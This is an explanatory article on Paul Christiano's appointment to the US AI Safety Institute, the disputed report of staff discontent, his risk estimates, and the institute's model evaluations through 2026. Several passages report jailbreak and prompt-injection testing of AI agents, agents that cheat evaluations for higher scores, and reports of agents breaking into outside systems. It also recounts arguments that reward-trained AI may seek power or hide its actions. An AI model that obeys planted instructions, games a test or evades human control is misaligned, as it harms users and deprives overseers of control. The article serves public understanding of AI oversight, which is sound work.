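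Christiano was still an Anthropic trustee when VentureBeat published its story. He gave up the seat in April 2024 to take the government job, and the institute would soon agree to test Anthropic's models. This was the tie most likely to cause an ordinary conflict of interest, but VentureBeat did not mention it, although the article linked Christiano to effective altruism and named Anthropic as a company where effective altruists were influential.

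It is harder to say whether Christiano was a member of the effective altruism movement. He moved in its circles, posting on LessWrong and appearing on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. But taking part in the movement's discussions is much weaker evidence of loyalty than holding office in one of its organisations.

Christiano's beliefs are the best documented of the four because he published them. He thought there was a serious chance that advanced AI would do permanent harm to humanity. Many effective altruists agree, but their estimates vary so much that a hiring manager could not have guessed from the affiliation alone how dangerous a candidate thought AI was. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) collected figures from people who worry about AI. William MacAskill, who popularised longtermism,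 put the risk at 3%, Christiano at 10 to 20%, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy at 50%, though on a somewhat different question. The average among people working on alignment was about 30%. The median in a survey of machine learning researchers, most of whom have nothing to do with effective altruism, was 5 to 10%.

### What VentureBeat reported and on whose word

The article came out on the day Senate Democrats announced up to $10 million for the institute. An early copy, reposted as Kowatek's *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of ‘effective altruist’ AI researcher*, shows how strong the headline was. VentureBeat's evidence for the article's four main claims varied.

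| Claim | Source that VentureBeat gave |
|---|---|
| Staff members and scientists had threatened to resign | "At least two" unnamed people with direct knowledge of the situation |
| NIST had rushed Christiano through hiring, and nobody knew until that day | One of the unnamed people |
| Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had chosen him herself | None; the appointment "was said to come directly from" her |
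| Employees were outraged and feared for the institute's objectivity and integrity | None |

VentureBeat did not say that its unnamed sources worked at NIST. Someone with direct knowledge could be a NIST scientist, an official elsewhere in the Commerce Department, or a congressional aide who had heard from a NIST scientist. VentureBeat also did not say how many people had threatened to resign or whether they worked on AI. NIST employs thousands of people, so two scientists threatening to resign would hardly be a revolt, but losing them could be serious if they were the ones who knew how to measure AI systems.

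The claim that nobody at NIST knew about Christiano's hiring until the day of publication is hard to reconcile with the reported threats, because staff would have had to learn the news, become outraged and threaten to resign within hours. It is more likely that some people had known for a while and the source was exaggerating, or that the threats were first reactions that might not have lasted the week.

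VentureBeat edited its account of Raimondo's choice after publication. The current version calls the job "crucial, though non-political", but the words "though non-political" do not appear in the copy that Kowatek reposted. An administration can choose its political appointees freely, while agencies are supposed to fill other posts on merit through a set procedure. If a cabinet secretary picks someone for a career post, staff can reasonably ask whether anyone else was considered, whatever the candidate believes about AI. The added words therefore made the complaint about procedure more serious. But VentureBeat did not identify any step that NIST had skipped, and its evidence that Raimondo made the choice was hearsay.

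**Objectivity and integrity.** This is the only one of the four claims that concerns effective altruism, and VentureBeat quoted no one in support of it, even anonymously. Its sources may have said exactly this. Or they may have complained mainly about the speed of the hire, or about NIST spending its effort on speculative risks, and VentureBeat may have added effective altruism as the explanation. The site had already published articles on what it called a "widening web" of effective altruists in AI security, and it mentioned the planned RAND award again in this one. That was a legitimate subject to pursue, but it meant that VentureBeat already had an explanation available.

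VentureBeat said it had asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment and would update the article if they replied. The edited version has no reply from any of them.

The complaints in the article were about an opaque hiring process and ideological bias, and nobody accused Christiano of party loyalty. There was also a hint that the science he would bring was not up to NIST's standard, but only Divyansh Kaushik discussed the science under his own name.

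### Kaushik's comments

Kaushik was associate director for emerging technologies and national security at the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit. He spoke favourably of Christiano and sympathetically of the worried scientists, so later accounts could easily quote him for either side.

He pointed out that Biden's executive order had given NIST and the institute particular tasks, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for them. He also defended the speed of the hire on X, writing that people should celebrate if the institute could recruit someone quickly and that the order's tight deadlines required speed. This is a fairly good answer to the complaint about rushing, since NIST had used more than four months of its 270 days by the time of the article.

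But Kaushik also told VentureBeat that he understood the scientists' apprehension. He said NIST had always done careful, well-grounded measurement research and was now in "uncharted territory" because it had to test general-purpose models for hypothetical risks. He said Commerce's leadership was responsible for making sure appointments respected NIST's mission and methods. If an appointment drove away NIST's best scientists, he hoped the Secretary would weigh what she was losing and reconsider. He also hoped the institute would build on NIST's strengths and not try to remake the agency.

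Kaushik's comments don't confirm that anyone had threatened to resign, because he spoke only about what should happen if scientists left. In the remarks VentureBeat quoted, he worried about method rather than Christiano's beliefs, and that worry would have applied equally to a candidate with no ties to effective altruism.

Christiano trained in computer science, and nothing in his official biography suggests expertise in chemistry or biology. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon requires a person who can get the model to perform at its best, since a clumsy tester will miss abilities that a determined attacker would find. It also requires someone who can judge whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory. Christiano was qualified for the first job, but the institute would need weapons scientists for the second. The House Science Committee had already complained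 that AI safety research did too little to involve such specialists.

### Doubts and replies on the EA Forum

Effective altruists discussed the article on the EA Forum, the movement's main website for debate. They had an obvious reason to want it to be false and no inside information, but some read it more closely than the people who later repeated it.

The first commenter saw little in the article to support its headline and doubted that the anonymous sources worked at NIST. Another replied that a threat to resign is quite concrete, so "revolt" was not much of an exaggeration. This person thought the story was more likely than not to be broadly correct, but added that the headline was clearly misleading if only one or two people had made threats. A third commenter suggested that, since the number of threats was unknown, the two sources might be disgruntled people describing themselves.

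Others disagreed about what to infer from VentureBeat not saying where its sources worked. One side thought that a reporter with two NIST employees as sources would certainly have said so, since it would have strengthened the story. The other replied that a NIST employee might have asked the reporter not to, for fear that managers would trace the leak. Both arguments are plausible. A careful editor would often leave out the employer for the second reason, so the omission is only slight evidence against the sources.

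Not everybody on the forum was defensive. One commenter said the story was not a great sign for the movement's reputation, and another thought it clear that some NIST staff were upset about the connection with effective altruism as well as the haste. Somebody replied that the staff were probably objecting to views about existential risk, which is different from disliking a movement. Scientists who think a risk is too speculative to measure have a professional disagreement with Christiano, and management can respond by asking for better methods. That may not satisfy staff who distrust him because of his associations.

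### No later confirmation

The claim that NIST staff threatened to resign still rests on the two or more anonymous people who spoke to VentureBeat in March 2024. No NIST employee has since confirmed the threats in public, and neither the Commerce Department nor Christiano is known to have denied them. The lack of a documented resignation over his hiring does not refute the report, because a scientist could have left quietly for another job, and people who threaten to resign often stay.

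Some people at NIST were probably unhappy about the appointment, and at least one of them probably talked about leaving. It is unknown how many there were or whether effective altruism was their main reason. The evidence supports saying that unnamed sources reported threats of resignation, but not that NIST's scientists opposed Christiano because he was an effective altruist.

### The appointment in April 2024

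Raimondo went ahead with the appointment on 16 April 2024, naming Christiano the institute's head of AI safety along with four other new members of its leadership. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, she said the country needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" to reduce the risks of AI and gain its benefits, and that the five were the best in their fields. She did not mention the reported threats or effective altruism.

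The department said that Christiano would design and run tests of the most advanced models, focusing on abilities that matter for national security. He would also help write guidance on such tests and on ways for companies to reduce the risks. The reasons it listed for choosing him were his work on human feedback, which it called "a foundational technical AI safety technique", and his outside testing project. The department mentioned OpenAI and ARC but not his seat on Anthropic's trust.

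The other four appointees came from government and universities:

- Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who had managed research programmes at two federal agencies.
- Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, was a lawyer from another part of the Commerce Department.
- Rob Reich, the senior adviser, was a Stanford political scientist who would make sure that the institute heard from civil society groups.
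- Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, specialised in the social effects of new technology and had worked on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

An administration trying to give effective altruists control of the institute would probably have chosen a different group. Critics could still answer that the others had jobs in strategy, administration and outreach, while Christiano would decide how to test the models, and that the tests were what mattered.

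NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said in the same announcement that the five would help establish the "measurement science" behind safe AI. She may have chosen those words to reassure people who feared for NIST's methods. But she reported to Raimondo and could hardly have criticised the appointments in Raimondo's press release, so her welcome is weak evidence of what her staff thought.

Some press coverage focused on Christiano's view of AI's dangers. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) also said that the five included an "AI 'doomer'", slang for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. The article's opening paragraph said he had once predicted a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom.

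### The "50 percent chance" of doom

Christiano gave the figure in an April 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast. According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, the hosts asked him about the scenario associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano thought a sudden catastrophe was less likely than Yudkowsky did, and expected several periods of acceleration first. Bove quotes him as saying "Overall, maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. He also put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20%.

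SiliconANGLE shortened the first remark to "A 50/50 chance of doom", dropping "maybe" and "up to", though it printed the lower figure further down. Neither number was a forecast of a 50% chance of human extinction, and Christiano had said so in writing almost a year earlier. After the podcast he saw people misinterpreting his numbers, so he published a short post separating the outcomes that "doom" lumps together. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduced the full list, in which "powerful AI" means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

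| Outcome | Probability | How Christiano divided it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% later, from smarter systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

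The "50-50" figure corresponds to the 46% in the last row. In 26 of those 46 points, most people are still alive after ten years. Of these, 11 points are takeovers that do not kill most people in that time, and 15 are futures that humans ruin in some other way. AI turning against its makers accounts for slightly under half of the 46%. If "doom" means that everyone dies, the closer figure is the 20%, though that covers any outcome in which more than half of humanity dies, not only extinction.

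Christiano also warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% estimate for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his research. He did not recommend deferring to his judgement even on that, and certainly not on the rest.

In the discussion under the post, he said that the 15% would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent a takeover. Christiano thought that precautions could remove most of the risk from systems that humans build, which is a natural reason to take a job testing models. The label "doomer" fits this view poorly because it suggests someone who thinks the outcome is settled. He added that he had little sympathy for people who were confident either that the problem would be hard to solve or that it would be easy.

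Even with these distinctions, Christiano's estimate of a one-in-five chance that most people die within ten years of a new technology is alarming. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how people at AI companies and the public interpret such odds differently. Inside an AI company, a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but almost nobody would board an aircraft on those odds. Members of the public who took Christiano's figures as a warning did not misunderstand him, even if they had the wrong figure.

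Many experts also think that such estimates are far too high. Bove quotes Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, calling the idea of AI developing uncontrollable powers overnight "utterly impossible". That objection applies more to Yudkowsky than to Christiano, who thought the most likely route to disaster was a slow one, in which society comes to depend on AI everywhere before the systems turn against it. A stronger objection to Christiano is that his figures do not come from a model or a record of past cases, so nobody can check them. He concedes this. It was a good reason for the institute to keep his estimates out of its findings, but not to reject him unless his tests depended on them.

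Christiano's stated concern has since become more immediate. In September 2026, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and again described the numbers as subjective beliefs. In 2023, using a slightly different definition, he had put the risk of takeover by systems that humans build at 15% over the whole undated period before AI made human labour obsolete.

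Two months later Christiano gave a lecture in Toronto. *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, from the Romanian channel Antena 3, covered it, citing Business Insider. He told the audience that most of them would most likely die in an accident caused by AI, and that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. The first remark sounds like a probability above one half. It could also mean that AI is the most likely single cause of death for the people in the room, which may be true at a much lower probability if every other cause is even less likely. By then Christiano was on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and in October BetaKit had also listed him as a senior technical adviser to the institute.

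## Christiano's work at the institute, 2024 to 2026

Christiano took up his post in April 2024, weeks after VentureBeat reported that NIST staff feared for the institute's objectivity. Because he thought AI might destroy humanity, they worried he would focus the institute on that danger or make its results sound more alarming than they were. The institute's published work provides a partial check on these fears. It covers about two years, up to June 2026, when the administration stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments.

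### The agreements with AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with the institute in August 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on measuring what the models could do and reducing the risks.

NIST (2026) set out the working terms in a slide presentation to its advisory committee that March. AI companies normally forbid customers to attack their models, but they let the institute's staff try to jailbreak them, which means getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The institute gives the company its results in confidence so that the company can improve its safeguards. The public therefore sees only some of the results and cannot tell what share.

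Christiano had worked at OpenAI and was a trustee of Anthropic until that April. But the two companies were among the few building the most capable models, so the institute would have approached them no matter who ran its tests. Later agreements covered xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing these agreements and did not explain why.

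The institute also has research agreements with organisations that do not build leading models, which give it access to private tests and data. NIST's list of these partners includes METR, which houses the outside testing project that Christiano started, and RAND, which Politico had named as the recipient of the award that House members questioned in December 2023. NIST describes the agreements as cooperative research and data-transfer agreements. A federal agency cannot pay its partner under a cooperative research agreement, so RAND's place on the list is not a continuation of that award. The other partners include Carnegie Mellon, the University of Illinois and the company Scale AI, and more than 290 organisations belong to a wider consortium. Few other organisations had METR's experience of testing models from outside, though its inclusion could look like a favour to Christiano's former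 colleagues.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institute published its first results in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December it published results on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The US and British institutes each ran their own tests of both models during a short period before release. They tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested whether Claude's safeguards held.

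The US institute's hacking test used 40 public exercises from security competitions. The model worked as an agent that could run commands, read the output and decide what to try next. In each exercise, it had to break into a deliberately flawed system and find a hidden piece of text. The test is easy to score fairly because the model either finds the text or doesn't. The best earlier model had solved 35% of the exercises. Claude solved 32.5%, and the newer o1 solved 45%.

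In the AI development test, the model had to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning system. The institute scored the result from 0%, for no improvement, to 100%, for the best that humans had achieved. Claude averaged 57%, while the best earlier model averaged 48% and o1 scored about the same. Claude fell short of human experts on most biology tasks and did best at working with DNA and protein sequences.

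The US institute's testers bypassed Claude's safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public, though the institute added that other companies' systems had similar weaknesses. This is modest evidence against the suspicion that Christiano's former seat at Anthropic would lead the institute to treat the company leniently. It is not publicly known whether he worked on the test.

These results do not look exaggerated. The two institutes called their findings preliminary and compared each model with earlier ones, without declaring any model safe or dangerous. An office trying to frighten the public would probably not have led with a model that was slightly worse at hacking than its predecessor. Anyone can repeat the 40 exercises, including scientists who reject Christiano's views on extinction. The British institute also used some private exercises, which outsiders cannot repeat.

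### The evaluations of Chinese models

The institute's priorities changed under Trump. His July 2025 AI Action Plan directed NIST to evaluate leading Chinese models, including for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. A March 2026 NIST presentation has a heading for "rapid-fire" evaluation of such models.

The first large evaluation came out on 30 September 2025 and covered DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes how the institute compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The American models did better on nearly all of them. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese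 rival DeepSeek*, the widest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity.

The most striking figures in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concern security. The institute tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read during routine jobs, such as an email. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. When the institute used a common jailbreak to make plainly malicious requests, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, and the American models with 8%. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

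Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the Action Plan for the evaluation, which he called a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*. His department therefore had an obvious interest in an American win. The choice of measures also suited that interest, since a test for Communist Party narratives can make only Chinese models look bad. But DeepSeek's models are free to download, so other researchers can run the security tests. A gap between 94% and 8% is also too large for a small quirk in the method to explain.

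The institute's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, in April 2026, was less favorable to the United States. The institute judged it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That is a short lead in an industry where companies release new models every few months. The institute has also evaluated Kimi and GLM, two other Chinese model families.

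If anyone's politics influenced the choice of these subjects, it was the administration's. Worry about human extinction would not explain why a tester counts how often a chatbot repeats Beijing's position on a disputed topic.

### How much weight loss of control received

Little of the institute's published record concerns loss of control, the danger most closely associated with effective altruism. Even Christiano's job description concerned national security, and the institute's first draft guidance for companies, in July 2024, covered deliberate misuse of models. By March 2026 NIST listed tests of general ability (software engineering, reasoning and mathematics), of cyber, chemical and biological dangers, of Chinese models and of hijacking. The list did not include loss of control, although Biden's executive order had named the evasion of human control among the dangers of powerful models.

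Some of the institute's work comes close to Christiano's concerns. The AI development test is relevant to the fear that AI will improve itself faster than humans can supervise. The institute has also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations to get a higher score, ignoring what their testers wanted. This is a small version of the failure Christiano worries about. Hijacking is a different problem because a human attacker takes control of the agent. None of these tests measured whether a model would resist correction or shutdown.

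Every hacking test also serves Christiano's concern, because an AI would need hacking skills to escape its developers. But foreign spies and criminals are reason enough to run them. Biden's order had asked for work on cyber and weapons risks before Christiano arrived, and a head of AI safety who dismissed the risk of extinction would have run much the same tests.

The published topics show the institute's priorities, which two presidents largely set, but they don't show what Christiano argued for internally. The public record would be the same whether he proposed loss-of-control tests and lost the argument, ran them in confidence under the company agreements, or decided that nobody could yet measure the risk well enough. The record is strong evidence, however, against the fear that he would turn the institute's public work into a campaign about extinction.

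Effective-altruism ties explain less about the quality of the institute's science, where the more important complaint may be about capacity. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents accompanying their 2026 models, listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The American testers were able to find such weaknesses, since OpenAI credited their institute in 2025 with finding security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The British institute has more than three times the staff.

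The American institute acquired some of the expertise that critics said it lacked. It leads a taskforce on AI and national security that includes the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Those agencies employ the weapons scientists and biologists whom Christiano's tests needed. The institute has also drafted guidance on making AI evaluations valid and reproducible.

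### His position under two administrations

The Trump administration kept Christiano on when it renamed the institute in June 2025. He outlasted several of its leaders, including Chris Fall, who became director in spring 2026 and resigned that July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The administration had thus employed one of the best-known people associated with effective altruism for more than a year and a half before it attacked the movement by name.

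His title during 2026 is less certain. By June his first-person profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, described him as a "technical advisor" at the institute. In July Transformer called him head of AI safety. His own description is the better evidence, and Transformer may have relied on his old title. He probably moved from running the safety work to advising on it before the summer of 2026, though no announcement gives a date.

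The sources disagree more sharply about September. On the 9th, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board. Reports over the next two days described his government job in different ways:

- Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) used the past tense, stating that he "served as" a senior adviser to the institute.
- Mint wrote that he "has also worked" there.
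- Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left the institute but was still a senior technical adviser at a government safety office in the Commerce Department.
- Raj called him a current technology adviser to the US government.

The Foundation wrote in its announcement that Christiano "is a Senior Tech Advisor" at the institute and that in that role he would recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He would need to do so only if he was staying. Financial News probably mistook his departure from the head-of-safety job for a departure from the institute, since the office it described sounds like the institute itself. Christiano therefore held both positions from 9 September 2026, and BetaKit still listed the government one in October. No source gives a date on which he left the government.

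The recusal covers every company's models, which is wider than Financial News reported. The wider rule makes sense because a poor result for Anthropic could help OpenAI. But NIST had hired Christiano in 2024 to design and run model tests, so his second position kept him from doing the main work of his first. He could presumably still advise on guidance, standards and research methods, but OpenAI might follow the advice he helped shape.

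At OpenAI he also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety practices and has the formal power to stop a release, and became a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. Axios reported that he had joined both boards as a director, but the Foundation's account is more precise.

### His statement of 9 September 2026

Christiano explained his decision on his personal blog the same day. He thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

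Christiano began with the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of it within 18 months, and he thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once that happens, better AI systems do better research, which produces still better AI systems. He wrote that if this loop is strong enough, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligent AI.

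Companies train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. Christiano's other premise was that an agent trained to get as much reward as possible might learn to seek power, undermine human control or hide what it has done, because these can all bring more reward. He wrote that recent incidents had shown that this was more than a theoretical possibility. He didn't name the incidents, but Raj linked his appointment to cases in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing.

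Based on these two arguments, Christiano expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and thought most people could then die. His estimate of a 15% risk over three years depends on each step of this reasoning. The first step is the weakest, because automated researchers still need computing power to run their experiments and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Christiano acknowledged both problems and called the evidence "very uncertain". The argument about training has firmer support, because agents have already misbehaved in pursuit of a score, though breaking into a computer during a test is far less serious than a lasting takeover.

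Christiano wanted governments to coordinate at home and abroad. He thought companies could meanwhile strengthen safeguards, slow down where necessary, share evidence about risks and agree on common standards. He said people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The institute exists to supply that kind of evidence, but he did not mention it or his government job. The danger he now described as acute was missing from the institute's published tests and from the examples in its mandate.

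### Reactions

The press reported the statement alongside the news that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had quit the day before, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Mint pointed out that Christiano, unlike Coxon, had avoided criticising individual companies.

Financial News raised a more ordinary objection. AI companies were hiring people from government in quick succession, and some observers suspected the companies of seeking influence over regulation. Dean Ball, who had helped to draft Trump's AI Action Plan, had joined OpenAI in July, and Anthropic had made Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, a director in February. The objection applies to Ball and Liddell as much as to Christiano and has nothing to do with effective altruism. Financial News also reported that Christiano and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both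 been involved in the movement and had once lived together. It wrote that this was in the mid-2010s, when both worked at OpenAI, but Christiano only joined in 2017, so the details are unreliable. If they did share a home, their friendship was a more direct reason than a shared philosophy for keeping Christiano off tests of Anthropic's models.

Some of the harshest criticism came from AI safety researchers. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one person said they had resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre where they considered Christiano the greatest influence. They thought that AI companies had captured much of the safety field and that Christiano, by joining OpenAI, was committing not to speak honestly about them. People who shared his fears about AI now worried that he would be too easy on an AI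 company, whereas the worry reported in March 2024 was that he would be too hostile to AI.

Another commenter replied that some thoughtful people should work inside powerful institutions even if they lose their public voice, and said this had already happened to Christiano, who largely stopped writing on LessWrong when he joined the government. This is one participant's impression, but it fits with his lack of public campaigning during those years.

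In the same discussion, a commenter asked whether Christiano had signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when he left in 2021. Christiano evidently replied himself, confirming that he had signed the company's standard agreement and had never spoken about it publicly. For a government official who tests the company's models, such a promise would be a more serious problem than any view about extinction. In May 2024, before it agreed to let the institute test its models, OpenAI said it was releasing former employees from these clauses. Christiano added that he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST and still owned none. Nobody in the discussion accused the institute of biased tests.

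## How the ties figured in the institute's overhaul, November 2024 to the end of 2025

Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024. Over the next seven months the institute lost its first director, faced reports of mass layoffs and was renamed. Critics had by then spent a year publicising its links to effective altruism, but none of the officials who carried out the changes is known to have publicly given those links as the reason. Several prominent people, including two of Trump's advisers, attacked effective altruism in this period, but most of them were targeting Anthropic, Open Philanthropy or the Biden White House.

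### Senator Cruz's letter about a British think tank

On 21 November 2024 Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that researches AI policy, had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do and who pays them. GovAI had commented on federal AI policy, and its staff had lobbied in Washington. That week it also held a conference in San Francisco with the British AI Safety Institute.

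In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz named the American institute once, noting that GovAI belonged to its consortium. He also thought GovAI had helped shape the institute's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, because the draft cites GovAI several times. Both links are weak, since the consortium has more than 290 members and government documents normally cite the research they draw on.

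Cruz did not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, though he had brought up both earlier that year. He could have done so again, because GovAI began at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Christiano was once a research associate. Instead he wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He defined the "safety" that worried technocrats and academics as a matter of "disinformation" and "bias and underrepresentation", and he feared that governments would use it as an excuse to censor speech. Effective altruists rarely put those concerns first, and most of them are raised by researchers who accuse effective altruists of neglecting present harms.

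After Biden left office, Cruz made a similar argument about the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had received federal grants. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he objected that it had joined the institute's consortium, which he said had asked its members to promote AI "fairness". He claimed the real aim was a regulatory framework for "policing speech". In both cases, Cruz used a nonprofit's membership of the consortium as evidence against the nonprofit and Biden's AI policy.

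### Elizabeth Kelly's departure

On 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Trump's inauguration and a year after her appointment, Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving. She gave no reason and wrote that the institute's "future is bright", Dastin reported for Reuters. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order, but nobody outside the administration knew what he planned for the institute. The South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course* cited unnamed people for the news and linked it to the change of policy. There is no public evidence that anyone told her to go.

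Kelly's best-documented tie was to Biden. Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, noted that she had helped write the 2023 order as an economic adviser in his White House. Heads of new offices often leave when the other party takes over, and Kelly's office existed to carry out an order that the new president had just cancelled. Her official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly*, lists jobs at the White House, at the bank Capital One and in law, and no employer from the effective altruism movement. Unlike Christiano, she was not linked to the movement by the press while she was in office.

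In March 2025 Kelly joined Anthropic as its head of beneficial deployments, according to The Daily Beast. The move raised an ordinary conflict-of-interest question. Under Kelly the institute had signed its testing agreement with Anthropic and tested one of its models, and a tester who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. The published results offer little support for that suspicion, since they were unflattering about Claude's safeguards. It is not publicly known when Kelly and Anthropic began to discuss the job.

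### The layoffs reported in February 2025

On 19 February 2025, two weeks after Kelly's announcement, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's 3,400 employees. The cuts, part of the government-wide efficiency drive under Elon Musk, targeted workers still on probation, which typically lasts a year from the start date. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that the institute was especially exposed because it was so new that most of its staff were on probation.

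The same rule threatened jobs in the NIST office that paid CHIPS Act subsidies to semiconductor manufacturers, though nobody had accused that office of employing effective altruists. It was a poor way to remove people with a particular belief, because it applied to recent hires whatever they believed and would have spared any effective altruist who had been in government long enough. Christiano had started only ten months before, so he was probably on probation himself, but he kept his job.

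Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department answered Meyer's request for comment. Two of the institute's defenders talked about security and competition in the remarks Meyer quoted, and neither was answering a charge about effective altruism. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the cuts would deprive the country of the ability to spot when AI might cause nuclear or biological disasters. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called them "a gift to China".

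The reports also seemed at odds with the views of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whom the Senate had confirmed the day before. At his hearing three weeks earlier he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he wanted a "light-touch model" based on standards, like the one NIST had used in cybersecurity. Meyer noted that Musk's companies xAI and Tesla had not joined OpenAI, Google and others in helping the institute. The administration was firing probationary staff across the government, however, which weakens any suggestion that this was a motive for the cuts. Meyer wrongly thought the institute was "effectively done for". It is unclear how many of its staff lost their jobs.

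### The renaming of June 2025

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He said the center would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial AI systems secure. He did not mention effective altruism, Open Philanthropy, Christiano or Anthropic.

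Lutnick's complaint makes more sense as a criticism of Biden's AI policy in general, since the institute never had the power to limit anyone. In his November letter, Cruz had objected to a NIST guide to the risks of generative AI, published in July 2024, because it covered the production of misinformation and hate speech. He compared the guide with the government's efforts to police social media during the pandemic. Lutnick's word "censorship" fits that guide far better than it fits tests of whether a model can hack a computer.

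The center's new duties included assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries and defending American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, both of which would have been unusual under Biden. But it stayed inside NIST and kept the voluntary agreements and the evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. FedScoop judged its main role "more or less the same". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise reported that testing would continue, in support of a lighter approach to regulation.

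Two details in the center's list of duties could reflect a dislike of effective altruists' priorities, though neither is strong evidence. The center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that would suit someone who thinks human extinction by AI is too speculative to study. But the House Science Committee had asked for better-grounded research in 2023 without mentioning the movement, and the three examples of demonstrable risk include biosecurity, a long-standing concern of effective altruists. The center was also to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems, whereas effective altruists worry that any advanced system might deceive its makers. A Commerce Secretary preoccupied with China would have written that duty in much the same way.

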